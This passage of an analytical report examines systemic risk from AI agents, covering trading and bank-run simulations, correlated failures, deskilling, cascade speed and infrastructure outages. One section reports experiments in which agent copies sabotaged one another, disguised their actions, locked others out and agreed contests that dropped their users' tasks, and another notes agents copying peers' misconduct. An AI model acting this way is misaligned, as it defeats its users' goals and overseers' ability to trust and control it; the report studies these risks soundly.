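This calm depends on the type of AI and its instructions. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) describes a game in which investors can leave a fund early at the others' expense. Language models stayed close to what economic theory recommends, but programs that learned by trial and error left too soon. Hansen and Lee found that their models sometimes followed the crowd when told how to maximise profit, an instruction a trading firm would probably give. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that models tended to expect recent price rises to continue, as human investors do, and that changing the instructions could enlarge or shrink a bubble.

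Newer experiments also show that agents can be stable among copies of themselves but unstable when mixed with other models. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a market where six traders forecast the price of an asset worth 60. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Groups of people had produced bubbles in five of six such markets. With six copies of one model, four of the models always produced a bubble, one did so in 40% of runs and ten never did. With six different models, 52% of 50 runs had a bubble, although only two of the six had produced bubbles when trading with their own copies.

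One reason is that the agents adapted. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 when it traded with copies of itself. When this forecast lost money among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model prone to bubbles, Gemini began to predict what the others would do. It then earned about 38% more than they did and made the price swings worse. GPT-5 Mini also abandoned its first strategy in the same position, but it made the swings smaller. Like the driver on the flooded road, both models dropped a rule that was failing, but this isn't enough to stabilise a market when traders can profit from following the trend.

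Agents also run on banks. Fu and colleagues gave 15 agents deposits in a simulated bank that would survive if enough of them left their money in. Across seven recent models, the bank failed in 77% of runs. This shows that replacing people with agents doesn't remove the reason to run, but it can't show that agents are worse than human depositors, because the researchers didn't test people and designed the game so that failure was likely without coordination. In another simulation, reported in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), 81% of uninsured deposits left the failing bank but only 35% of insured ones did, so deposit insurance, a safeguard designed for people, may work on agents too.

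Even if agents cause fewer crises than people, the worst ones could become more common. Suppose a human-run system has ten crises a century and people fail to contain 1% of them, for an average of 0.1 catastrophes a century. If an agent-run system has only four crises a century but 5% of them are not contained, the average is 0.2. The agent-run system would look safer in most decades but would average twice as many catastrophes.

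### Whether agents correct themselves

If agents could notice and repair their own collective failures, losing human error-correction would matter less. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a direct test. The researchers asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, but told each to use a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and watched each episode for four hours.

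All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In many of these truces, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile aims, then removed their harmful code, apologised and asked for a human to step in.

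This is strong evidence that agents can learn to correct themselves and that results from older models can be too pessimistic, but not that agents correct themselves before causing damage. In some of the Mythos episodes, one agent ended the conflict by force and then reversed its actions. That is harmless in a test, but an agent can't reverse a missed insulin delivery. Three agents that share a machine can find one another and leave messages, which thousands of agents in a market may be unable to do. The experiment is also more about conflict than accidental cascades, because each agent meant to obstruct the others.

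Agents may also settle on solutions that their users do not want. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. One agent proposed measures that looked neutral but were likely to favour its own language. A truce between agents that buy food for rival supermarkets could also suit the agents but leave shoppers worse off.

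Correction also requires a group to listen when one member notices something. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, and only by pooling the facts they held individually could they see that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of people often make the same mistake. The best current models are therefore much better at this than earlier ones, but a population of agents will probably include many cheaper and older models.

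An agent's request for human help is useful only if someone is available to answer it. If 100,000 agents each need help once a month and each request takes a person 15 minutes, the requests add up to 25,000 hours of work a month, which about 160 full-time staff can handle. If a cascade makes all the agents ask at once, the same staff will need almost four working weeks to answer them. Stopping to wait is the right behavior for an agent, but its work goes undone until someone responds.

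### Losing the skill and the staff to step in

The people who respond also need to know what to do. Aviation has the longest experience of this problem, because airline pilots now fly by hand for only a small part of most flights. Casner, Geven and colleagues studied 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Werfelman (2015) reports that the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand well, even those who said they rarely practised. Some of their mental skills had faded, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display.

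*Flying the Needles*, a larger study, found that hand-flying skill fades too. In it, 126 randomly selected pilots flew a manual approach, and long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Practice seems to protect manual skill, but the loss of mental skills may be a bigger obstacle to people correcting errors. A pilot who can still steer but doesn't know where the plane is may not realise that anything needs correcting.

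The evidence from medicine is mixed. In a Polish study, doctors became worse at finding precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI after they began using it routinely. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). But an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, so the decline may be due to overwork instead.

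Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. They found no significant loss of skill. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. But the confidence interval allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial makes a rapid collapse of skill unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate loss, or a larger one after ten years.

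All these pilots and doctors still had their jobs. A company that automates a task may keep few people who have ever done it, which can reduce its capacity to do the work by hand more than fading skill does. Suppose a food distributor has 100 clerks who each process 50 orders a day. It hands the work to AI agents and keeps ten clerks, who become 20% slower through lack of practice. If the agents fail, the ten clerks can process 40 orders each, or 400 of the usual 5,000. All 100 clerks, with the same loss of skill, could have processed 4,000. New clerks would take time to train, and the people who could train them may have left.

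### The bound that fails

The conditional bound holds only while people can intervene. Once they cannot, a probabilistic bound based on past crises also loses its basis, because people were correcting errors during almost all of those crises.

"People can intervene" is too vague a condition to check. An assessor should specify who would notice the harm and how soon, whether they may override the agents, and how much of the work they could do themselves. Companies can test how much work people could do by switching their agents off for a day. If the food distributor did this and its clerks processed 8% of the orders, a bound based on people taking over would be wrong for the other 92%.

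## Faster and more similar agents

People can take over from failing agents only if there is something left to save when they step in. In past crises they often had days to intervene, but with AI agents they may have only minutes. More agents may also fail at once, because many share a model or a set of rules. Both differences change the process that produced past losses, so the worst of those losses could be a poor guide to the worst future one.

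### Losses that double before anyone responds

Suppose a cascade's losses double every *d* hours and people take *t* hours to respond. By the time they act, the losses have multiplied by 2^(*t*/*d*). The table shows how an initial loss of $1 million grows if *t* stays at 24 hours while *d* shrinks.

| Doubling time (*d*) | Doublings in 24 hours | Loss when people respond |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2 | $4 million |
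| 4 hours | 6 | $64 million |
| 2 hours | 12 | $4.1 billion |
| 1 hour | 24 | $16.8 trillion |

Each halving of *d* squares the multiplier. A twelvefold increase in speed therefore turns a minor loss into one about as large as Stix and colleagues estimated for a slump on the scale of the Great Depression. A real cascade would run short of things to damage before it doubled 24 times. In the last row, the response would come too late to affect the outcome, so something else would have to stop the cascade.

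Speed makes a system's largest possible loss more likely, but it doesn't make that loss larger. If nobody can intervene in time, the better guide is the losses that past crises would have caused without a rescue. For 2007–09, Blinder and Zandi estimated that output would have fallen 14% without one.

The multiplier depends only on the ratio of *t* to *d*, so faster crises are no worse if the response speeds up equally. This may have happened before. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 cut the delay in news between the London and New York markets from about ten days to almost nothing, as the economist Jon Danielsson notes in his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials got news faster as well as traders, so *t* could fall along with *d*. With AI, Danielsson expects agents to react within milliseconds to seconds and funding to dry up within minutes to hours, while official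 policy still takes days to weeks.

Fast losses can also be easier to undo. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices were wrong for a few minutes, and nobody starved as a result. Starvation takes weeks, so people have time to correct a bad food price even if agents set it in a second. Speed is most dangerous where an agent's action does immediate harm, such as deleting medical records or shutting off a water supply. A bound on deaths may therefore need less adjustment for speed than a bound on financial losses, except where agents control equipment that people's lives depend on.

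### A model of AI-driven runs

Faster agents can make a crisis more likely to begin, as well as harder to stop. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model traders who each choose to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. Staying costs *c*, and pays *b* if the system survives. Running costs nothing and earns nothing. The system has a resilience *θ* between 0 and 1 and collapses if the share of traders who get out exceeds *θ*.

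No trader knows *θ* exactly or can see what the others will do. A trader on the borderline between running and staying treats every possible share of runners as equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then *θ*, so staying is worth *θb* − *c* on average, and the trader is indifferent when *θ* = *c*/*b*. The system collapses whenever its resilience is below that threshold.

Danielsson and Uthemann then assume that people are slower to get out than AI agents. A person who tries to run succeeds with probability *p*, while an AI agent always succeeds. If a fraction *μ* of traders are AI agents, the threshold becomes (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*]. Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6. The threshold is 0.30 if all traders are people, 0.40 if half are AI agents and 0.50 if all are. If resilience is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, replacing all the people with AI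 agents raises the chance of a crisis from 30% to 50%, even though the system is no less resilient.

The collapse of Archegos in 2021 shows why traders want to get out first. According to Danielsson, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while the slowest to sell, Credit Suisse and Nomura, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion.

AI agents may also have better information. In the model, this leaves the threshold unchanged, but fewer traders run when the system is sound and more run when it is not. Information that all the agents share is more dangerous, because a single public signal can cause a run by leading them all to expect one. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably reduce everyday volatility but make rare crises worse, and that a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

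The model is a good argument that runs could become more likely and more complete, but it doesn't measure losses. A crisis in the model either happens or doesn't, and being faster means having a better chance of getting out, with no measure of speed in hours. The model therefore gives no basis for calculating how much worse a future crisis could be than the worst on record.

### Authorities with their own AI

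The outcome also depends on how fast the authorities can act. Danielsson points out that an AI system that doesn't expect help in time has more reason to run, so a slow central bank makes crises more likely as well as more severe. Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks and regulators to have their own AI systems, connected directly to those of private firms. A regulator could then ask the firms' systems how they would react to an intervention, combine the answers and ask again, much faster than in today's stress tests.

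They also propose that the central bank automatically start emergency lending once prices have dropped by a certain amount. Agents that know this will happen gain nothing from a strategy that pays only if prices drop further. Investors rushed to sell before China's 2016 circuit breaker halted trading, but a credible promise of support gives traders less reason to hurry. If losses double every hour, responding within two hours instead of 24 means they grow by a factor of 4 instead of almost 17 million.

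Experiments with language models also suggest that arranging support early helps. In the bank-run simulation by Fu and colleagues, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26% when depositor agents could form coalitions whose members had to leave their money in until they gave notice. These commitments worked when enough agents made them before withdrawals began triggering more withdrawals.

However, a central bank that uses AI may make the same mistakes as the firms it supervises. Danielsson expects most authorities to end up with the same few models as private firms, and so with the same blind spots. If every firm's report contained the same error, a regulator could mistake their agreement for confirmation and respond faster to the wrong problem.

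### Why more agents may not average out errors

In a large group of independent agents, one agent's bad day usually coincides with another's good one. Similar agents lose this protection. Let *s*² be the variance of each agent's loss, which measures how widely the loss varies around its average. Let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' losses, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Each of the *n* agents contributes *s*² to the variance of the total, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs contributes *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss:

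[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] ÷ *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The term (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks as the number of agents grows, but *r* stays the same, so the variance of the average loss can't fall below *rs*².

If *r* is 0.3, the variance of the average loss is 0.37*s*² for ten agents, 0.307*s*² for 100 and 0.3000007*s*² for a million, so nearly all the reduction comes from the first ten. The standard deviation for a million agents is 0.55*s*, compared with 0.001*s* if they were independent. By this measure, a million agents with a correlation of 0.3 are only as diversified as 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent ones.

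This floor doesn't determine how bad the worst day would be, because different kinds of dependence can produce the same *r*. Take 1,000 agents that each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they are independent, more than 30 of them fail on fewer than one day in ten million. Now suppose that the agents sometimes rely on a shared data feed, which is wrong on 1% of days, and otherwise on private sources that are equally unreliable. Either of these arrangements gives a correlation of about 0.3:

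- Each agent has a separate 55% chance of using the feed on any given day. About 550 agents then fail together roughly once every 100 days.
- All the agents use the feed on a random 30% of days and private sources on the rest. All 1,000 then fail together about once every 333 days.

In every case, an average of ten agents fail each day, so a record of average losses would not reveal the danger. An assessor needs to know what the agents share as well as how strongly their losses are correlated.

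### Shared models and responses to other agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a monograph by two US Federal Reserve researchers, applies similar reasoning to rare, severe losses. It uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of periods. Suppose a fault in a shared model costs every agent $10,000 and occurs in 0.5% of periods. The fault adds only $50 to each agent's average loss but $5,000 to its expected shortfall, because it occurs in half of the worst 1% of periods. Adding more agents that use the same model doesn't reduce that amount.

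In one simulation, Nagaraj and Lee calculate how large a financial buffer each agent would need to cover its losses 99% of the time. A single agent needs $2,245. In a group of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, because they rarely fail together. If the 256 agents share a model, each needs $782, about five times as much. The inputs are illustrative and not calibrated to any real market, so the fivefold gap demonstrates the effect but does not estimate its size.

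They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any one model before problems occur, because monitoring can't remove the shared risk. But they also prove that using different models may not be enough, because agents can become correlated just by responding to one another, if they do so more strongly under stress. Suppose each agent would lose $1 on average by itself, and also loses a fraction *λ* of the other agents' average loss. The average loss then settles at $1 ÷ (1 − *λ*). If *λ* rises from 0.2 in calm periods to 0.6 under stress, the average loss doubles from $1.25 to $2.50. This happens to the whole population at once, even if every agent runs on a different model.

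Such behaviour has also occurred outside designed experiments. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how OpenAI agents copied one another's misconduct in 2026, and how some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. For this kind of correlation, Nagaraj and Lee recommend separating agents into groups that don't react to one another and face different conditions, or preventing them from deferring more to their peers under stress.

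### How alike agents are

Copies of one model can behave alike without communicating. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen almost any name. Asked to create something impressive, more than half of another group built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

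Agents choosing the same name does little harm, but similar behaviour is harmful when they compete for something scarce. In another Anthropic experiment, agents submitted jobs to a shared queue with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that tried the queue 30 times a second. In one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. This was a small emergent failure, because each agent was only trying to get its own work done.

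Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. This is worrying because a crisis tends to put many agents in the same situation. Two trading agents with different clients may face different conditions on a quiet day, but both face the same crash. A correlation measured in normal times could therefore underestimate how similarly agents behave in a crisis. Danielsson estimates that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days in 1,000 and survival on the other, so almost all the data would come from ordinary days.

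Using models from different makers may also help less than it seems. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that reflected the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared the rest. Averaging any number of such models would still leave about half of a single model's variance, which implies an *r* of nearly 0.5. More capable models were more alike, and sharing a maker made no significant difference. These results are based on 21 pairs of models, but the pairs overlap because they come from only seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would.

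Agents that behave alike can also help. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of agents rose. But when every agent read commentary falsely claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, the pricing error grew with the share of agents and reached five to seven times the baseline. The researchers planted the commentary, so this was not an emergent failure, but an unintentional error in a widely used news source could mislead agents in the same way.

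### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) provides the best evidence against treating a shared model as the main danger. It simulates AI agents that manage clients' shares. Each agent forms an opinion of the market, chooses investments, checks their risk and trades.

Kohli based share prices on the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022, and took the correlation between models from Ross and colleagues. The agents' choice of model was based on worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market. On these figures, the opinions of any number of agents are about as varied as those of two independent investors. Splitting the agents evenly among a very large number of providers would raise the equivalent number of investors to only 3.5.

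Yet relying on fewer models did not make market-wide crashes worse. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed down the average share price over five days, and reported the fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceeded. This fall grew with the agents' share of the market, from 0.6% when they managed 1% of it to 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones made no measurable difference. When agents acted more strongly on their opinions, the fall was 1.4% with a single provider and 2.1% with fully independent opinions.

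This is because agents usually fund purchases of one company's shares by selling another's. Agents with the same opinion therefore crowd into the same companies without taking much money out of the market as a whole. The whole market falls when agents reduce their total shareholdings, which they do mainly because of automatic rules. Some rules trigger sales when prices become more volatile, and others when a client's losses pass a limit. These rules react to the same market data whichever model an agent uses.

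Varying the settings of these rules from agent to agent reduced the fall by 52%. Combining this with slower trading and a cap on the agents' total trades reduced it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Agents that checked risk every day and traded immediately caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client about once a month, though these estimates are imprecise.

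Kohli's results are consistent with the correlation floor, because *r* in the formula is the correlation between losses, not between opinions. A shared model is still dangerous if it goes wrong. When one provider's agents all misread the news, the market fell by up to 1.05% if the provider had 80% of the agents, compared with 0.19% if it had 10%. An assessor should therefore check for shared selling rules and data as well as count the companies that make the models.

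Kohli also replayed seven past market declines with agents managing 10% of the market. The table shows how much the agents changed the fall from peak to trough.

| Decline | Fall without agents | Change with agents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, Long-Term Capital Management | 25.3% | 2.5 deeper |
| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | 1.1 deeper |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 shallower |
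| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 deeper |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.9 deeper (could be zero) |
| 2020, COVID-19 | 39.7% | 8.6 deeper |
| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | 0.2 shallower (could be zero) |

The agents did the most harm in the sudden crash of 2020, which they made about a fifth deeper. In the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, they sold early and bought again before prices reached bottom. The results give the upper-bound argument some support, because 2008 remained the worst of the seven even though the agents made it slightly milder, and no simulated decline with agents was deeper than the real one in 2008.

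That result depends partly on Kohli's assumptions. In the main version, each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, which limits cascades. Kohli also tried a version in which prices fell in proportion to sales and every agent had automatic selling rules. In that version, raising the agents' share of the market from 5% to 20% increased the five-day price fall from 3.1% to 10.5%. The same fourfold increase would roughly double the fall in the main version.

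The simulation also moves one day at a time and stops the agents from pushing the market down further once it has fallen 7% in a day. It therefore can't show losses that double within minutes. It doesn't include bonds, bank lending or jobs, so it can suggest how far share prices might fall but not how much output the economy would lose or how many people would die.

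## Failures that spread between sectors

A fall in share prices harms most people only if it spreads to jobs, payments or essential supplies. Past crises spread this way, but rarely far enough to stop several essential services at once. Banks failed in the Great Depression while farms, railways and waterworks could still operate. During most blackouts, shopkeepers could take cash and doctors could write on paper. Each sector had its own equipment, suppliers and staff. Stocks of food, fuel and cash also gave people time to repair one sector before another ran short.

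The upper-bound argument depends on an unstated assumption that failures stay within one sector. The record of blackouts shows how much harm power cuts do when lorries, phones and banks mostly work. Suppose a hospital's generator has enough fuel for 48 hours. The hospital can get through a three-day power cut if lorries bring more fuel, and it can get through three days without deliveries if the power stays on. If both happen together, it spends a day without electricity. Neither failure alone would have killed anyone there, so adding up the worst cases from the two records leaves out the deaths that day could cause.

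### Two networks that depend on each other

The danger is greater when two sectors depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in Nature in 2010) presents the best-known model of this. The model has two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, which needs that station for electricity. A node (a station or a computer) also fails if it is cut off from the main connected group of nodes in its own network.

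Failures then pass back and forth:

1. Some power stations fail at random.
2. Other stations lose their connection to the main group, so they fail too.
3. Every computer that relied on one of these stations fails.
4. The computer network has a different layout, so these losses cut off a different set of computers, which also fail.
5. The stations that relied on those computers fail, and the process repeats until every remaining node has both a working partner and a connection to its main group.

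Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, *k* the average number of links per node, and *S* the share still working at the end. In a large random network, a node has a link to the main group with probability 1 − *e*^(−*kS*). A single network therefore ends with *S* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kS*)). With two networks, a node and its partner in the other network both need such a link, so *S* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kS*))².

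Squaring that term changes how the system fails. In a single network, *S* shrinks smoothly and reaches zero when *p* falls to 1/*k*. In the coupled networks, *S* is still about 1.26/*k* when *p* falls to a threshold of about 2.46/*k*, and it drops straight to zero below that. If *k* is 4, the thresholds are 25% for one network and 61.4% for two.

| Nodes that survive the initial failure | Still working at the end, one network | Still working at the end, two coupled networks |
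|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | None |
| 30% | 9% | None |
| 25% | None | None |

Coupling makes little difference when failures are small. But when the initial damage grows from 38% to 39% of nodes, the coupled system goes from being more than a third functional to collapsing completely. Someone who had seen only the smaller failures would have no reason to expect this.

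The collapse can also seem to be ending. A review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), also titled *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, describes simulations with 128,000 nodes just below the threshold. The number of working nodes barely changed for many rounds, then suddenly dropped to zero.

A single network with a few very well-connected hubs usually withstands random failures, because most failures miss the hubs. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that such networks are more fragile than others when coupled, since a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network.

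### Partial dependence

Real networks rarely depend on each other completely, because some computers have backup power and some power stations can run without instructions. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on the other. The networks still collapsed abruptly when dependence was strong, but shrank gradually when it was weak.

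Suppose every computer needs a power station, but only some stations need a computer. If the two networks have the same average number of links, collapse changes from gradual to abrupt when about 21% of stations need a computer. With an average of four links, the computer network at that point collapses when 46% of stations survive the initial failure. It collapses at 40% if no stations need computers, and at 61% if all do. Reducing the stations' dependence on computers can therefore make the collapse gradual, and it lets the computer network withstand a larger initial failure. The computers still fail sooner than they would if they had their own electricity.

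These results assume that links can join any two nodes, however far apart. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) finds that in pairs of square grids, any dependence between the two makes the collapse abrupt. Power lines mostly join nearby places, so Parshani and colleagues' figure of 21% may understate the risk to a power grid. The figure may be a better guide to software, where distance matters less.

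### Whether real infrastructure fails this way

The model's assumptions are too pessimistic for most existing infrastructure. A model of the Polish power grid, for example, has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, or an average of 2.42 links per node. Two fully dependent random networks that sparse would need more than 100% of their nodes working to hold together (2.46 ÷ 2.42), so they would collapse before anything had failed. Real grids work partly because control networks tend to follow the same routes as the power lines, and partly because the dependence is incomplete.

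Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) simulated failures on the Polish grid with more realistic physics in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. When a power line fails, electricity reroutes along all parallel paths and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. In the simulations, a control centre collected measurements through a communication network every minute and ordered the smallest power cuts that would relieve the overloaded lines. Each simulation began with random failures of 5% of nodes, and the researchers varied the share of power nodes that had a communication link.

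The result depended on what happened when a link failed. More links made large blackouts less likely when communication equipment had perfect backup power, and also when the equipment failed in proportion to the local loss of power. More links made the grid more fragile only in a version where a power node shut down as soon as its communication link failed. Korkali and colleagues consider that version unrealistic because control equipment almost always has batteries and a power node without instructions usually keeps running.

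Havlin and colleagues attribute the Italian blackout of September 2003 to coupling between the power and communication networks. Korkali and colleagues reply that communication failures reportedly slowed the repairs but did not widen the blackout. Even on this account, coupling increased the harm by prolonging the blackout.

Other research suggests that a moderate amount of coupling is best. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that adding a few connections between two networks cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because the other could absorb some of its load. Adding many more connections raised the chance again. In Korkali and colleagues' models, however, the best results came with either no coupling or full coupling. There is probably no single level of coupling that is dangerous in every system.

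Korkali and colleagues argue convincingly that links can do more good than harm, but their argument omits one way AI agents could fail. In all three versions, the control centre either sends sensible instructions or loses contact. Agents that react badly to one another could stay connected and send harmful instructions, and a battery would only keep those instructions coming.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

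A shared supplier can disrupt many sectors without failures cascading back and forth between them. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers, which Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates was less than 1% of Windows computers. The update was available for only 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and was released because of a bug in the company's checking software. The effects were broad because many of the crashed computers belonged to organisations that run critical services.

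The insurer Parametrix estimates that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted about a quarter of the 500 largest American companies, including every airline among them. Its report *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) puts their direct losses at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft's losses and the knock-on effects on other businesses. Semafor reported that Parametrix estimated worldwide losses at up to $15 billion. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages, so it has an interest in high figures.

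Hospitals were among the worst affected. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could monitor from the internet. At least 239 of the disrupted services directly supported patient care, such as access to medical records, scans and fetal monitoring. Most services returned within six hours, but about 8% of the outages lasted more than two days. The study did not measure deaths.

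CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. About 99% of the affected type of software was running again by 29 July, ten days after the crash, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The failure therefore spread much faster than technicians could repair it, even with a known cause and a simple remedy.

Variety in operating systems limited the damage. Macs and Linux machines did not crash. Parametrix notes that software companies mostly use Linux on their cloud servers, so their services to other businesses largely kept working. If the same fault had affected Linux, many companies that had never bought CrowdStrike's product would have lost services they relied on.

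### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives a 24-second timeline. At 12:32:57, generators in Granada disconnected. Larger groups of generators disconnected 19 and 20 seconds later, and by 12:33:21 the Spanish grid had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco.

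The generators disconnected because the voltage was too high. Many had been helping to hold it down, so each loss raised it further and caused others to disconnect. Automatic power cuts had contained the European grid failure of 2006, but they could not stop this cascade because it was driven by excess voltage. Operators had other equipment that could lower the voltage, but they had to switch it on manually, and about 42% of its capacity was not connected in time.

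The Iberian Peninsula blackout affected more than 50 million people, and communications and transport failed or were severely disrupted (García-García, León-Gómez et al., 2025, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*). Planes stayed on the ground, shops and oil refineries closed, and hospitals suspended routine work (Power Technology, 2025). In the rest of Europe, the blackout affected only a small area of France near the border. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m. the next day, about 18 hours after the blackout began.

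Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, but the true number was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300, and finds no clear excess in Portugal. García-García and colleagues had earlier estimated 147 for Spain, with an interval that included zero. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in Spain, possibly because some of the people who died were frail and would have died within days anyway.

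Estimates of the blackout's cost to Spain range from less than €400 million (CaixaBank Research) to €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of GDP (a business lobby quoted by Insurance Journal, 2025). The government's preliminary upper estimate was €800 million (Catalan News, *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m*, 2025).

These two cases give the upper-bound argument some support. Both failures crossed many sectors, and neither caused a noticeable recession or more than a few hundred known deaths. But most services returned within a day, before stocks of food, fuel and medicine ran out. Hurricane Maria cut power in Puerto Rico for months, and the death toll there was roughly 250 times the estimate for Spain, relative to population. The hurricane also destroyed homes and roads, so the length of the power cut doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, a bound based on outages that lasted hours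 shouldn't be applied to one that could last weeks.

### How agents could link sectors

AI agents could connect sectors that now fail separately, most simply through a shared provider. Sharing a provider can make each sector's service more reliable but the worst outages for society much worse. Suppose ten essential sectors each run their own agents, which are out of service on 1% of days, independently of the other sectors. Three or more sectors are then down on the same day about once every 24 years. If all ten switch to one provider that is down on only 0.1% of days, each sector has a tenth as many outages, but all ten go down together about once every three years.

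Markets for the relevant services are already concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in late 2025. Chatbot use is even more concentrated, according to the figures used in Kohli's simulation, although companies that run agents may choose differently from people who use chatbots.

Market share is only a rough guide to the danger. More than half of the 500 largest American companies used CrowdStrike, according to Parametrix, but the outage disrupted only about a quarter of them. It also disrupted a third of the hospitals that Tully and colleagues monitored, even though it reached less than 1% of Windows computers. A more useful figure would be the share of each essential service that stops when a given provider fails. It should include indirect dependence, since a company that rents models from two developers gains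 little protection if both run them in the same data centre.

Agents also create links when they act in other companies' systems. A hospital's purchasing agent might order supplies through a wholesaler's agent, which then books lorries through a haulier's. If the hospital's agent mistakenly orders a hundred times too much, the wholesaler may run short and the haulier may send lorries to the wrong place. Each order is valid, so ordinary protection against crashes wouldn't stop the error. A clerk who phoned to check the order would have stopped the error from spreading, perhaps without thinking of the call as a safety measure.

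A third link is shared data. Power companies, insurers and food distributors might all use one weather service, and a false flood warning could lead their agents to cut power, suspend cover and divert deliveries on the same afternoon, even if the agents ran on entirely different models. Losing shared data can also hide the harm. After the Iberian blackout, Spain's mortality monitoring system stopped receiving reports for several days, when officials most needed to know about deaths.

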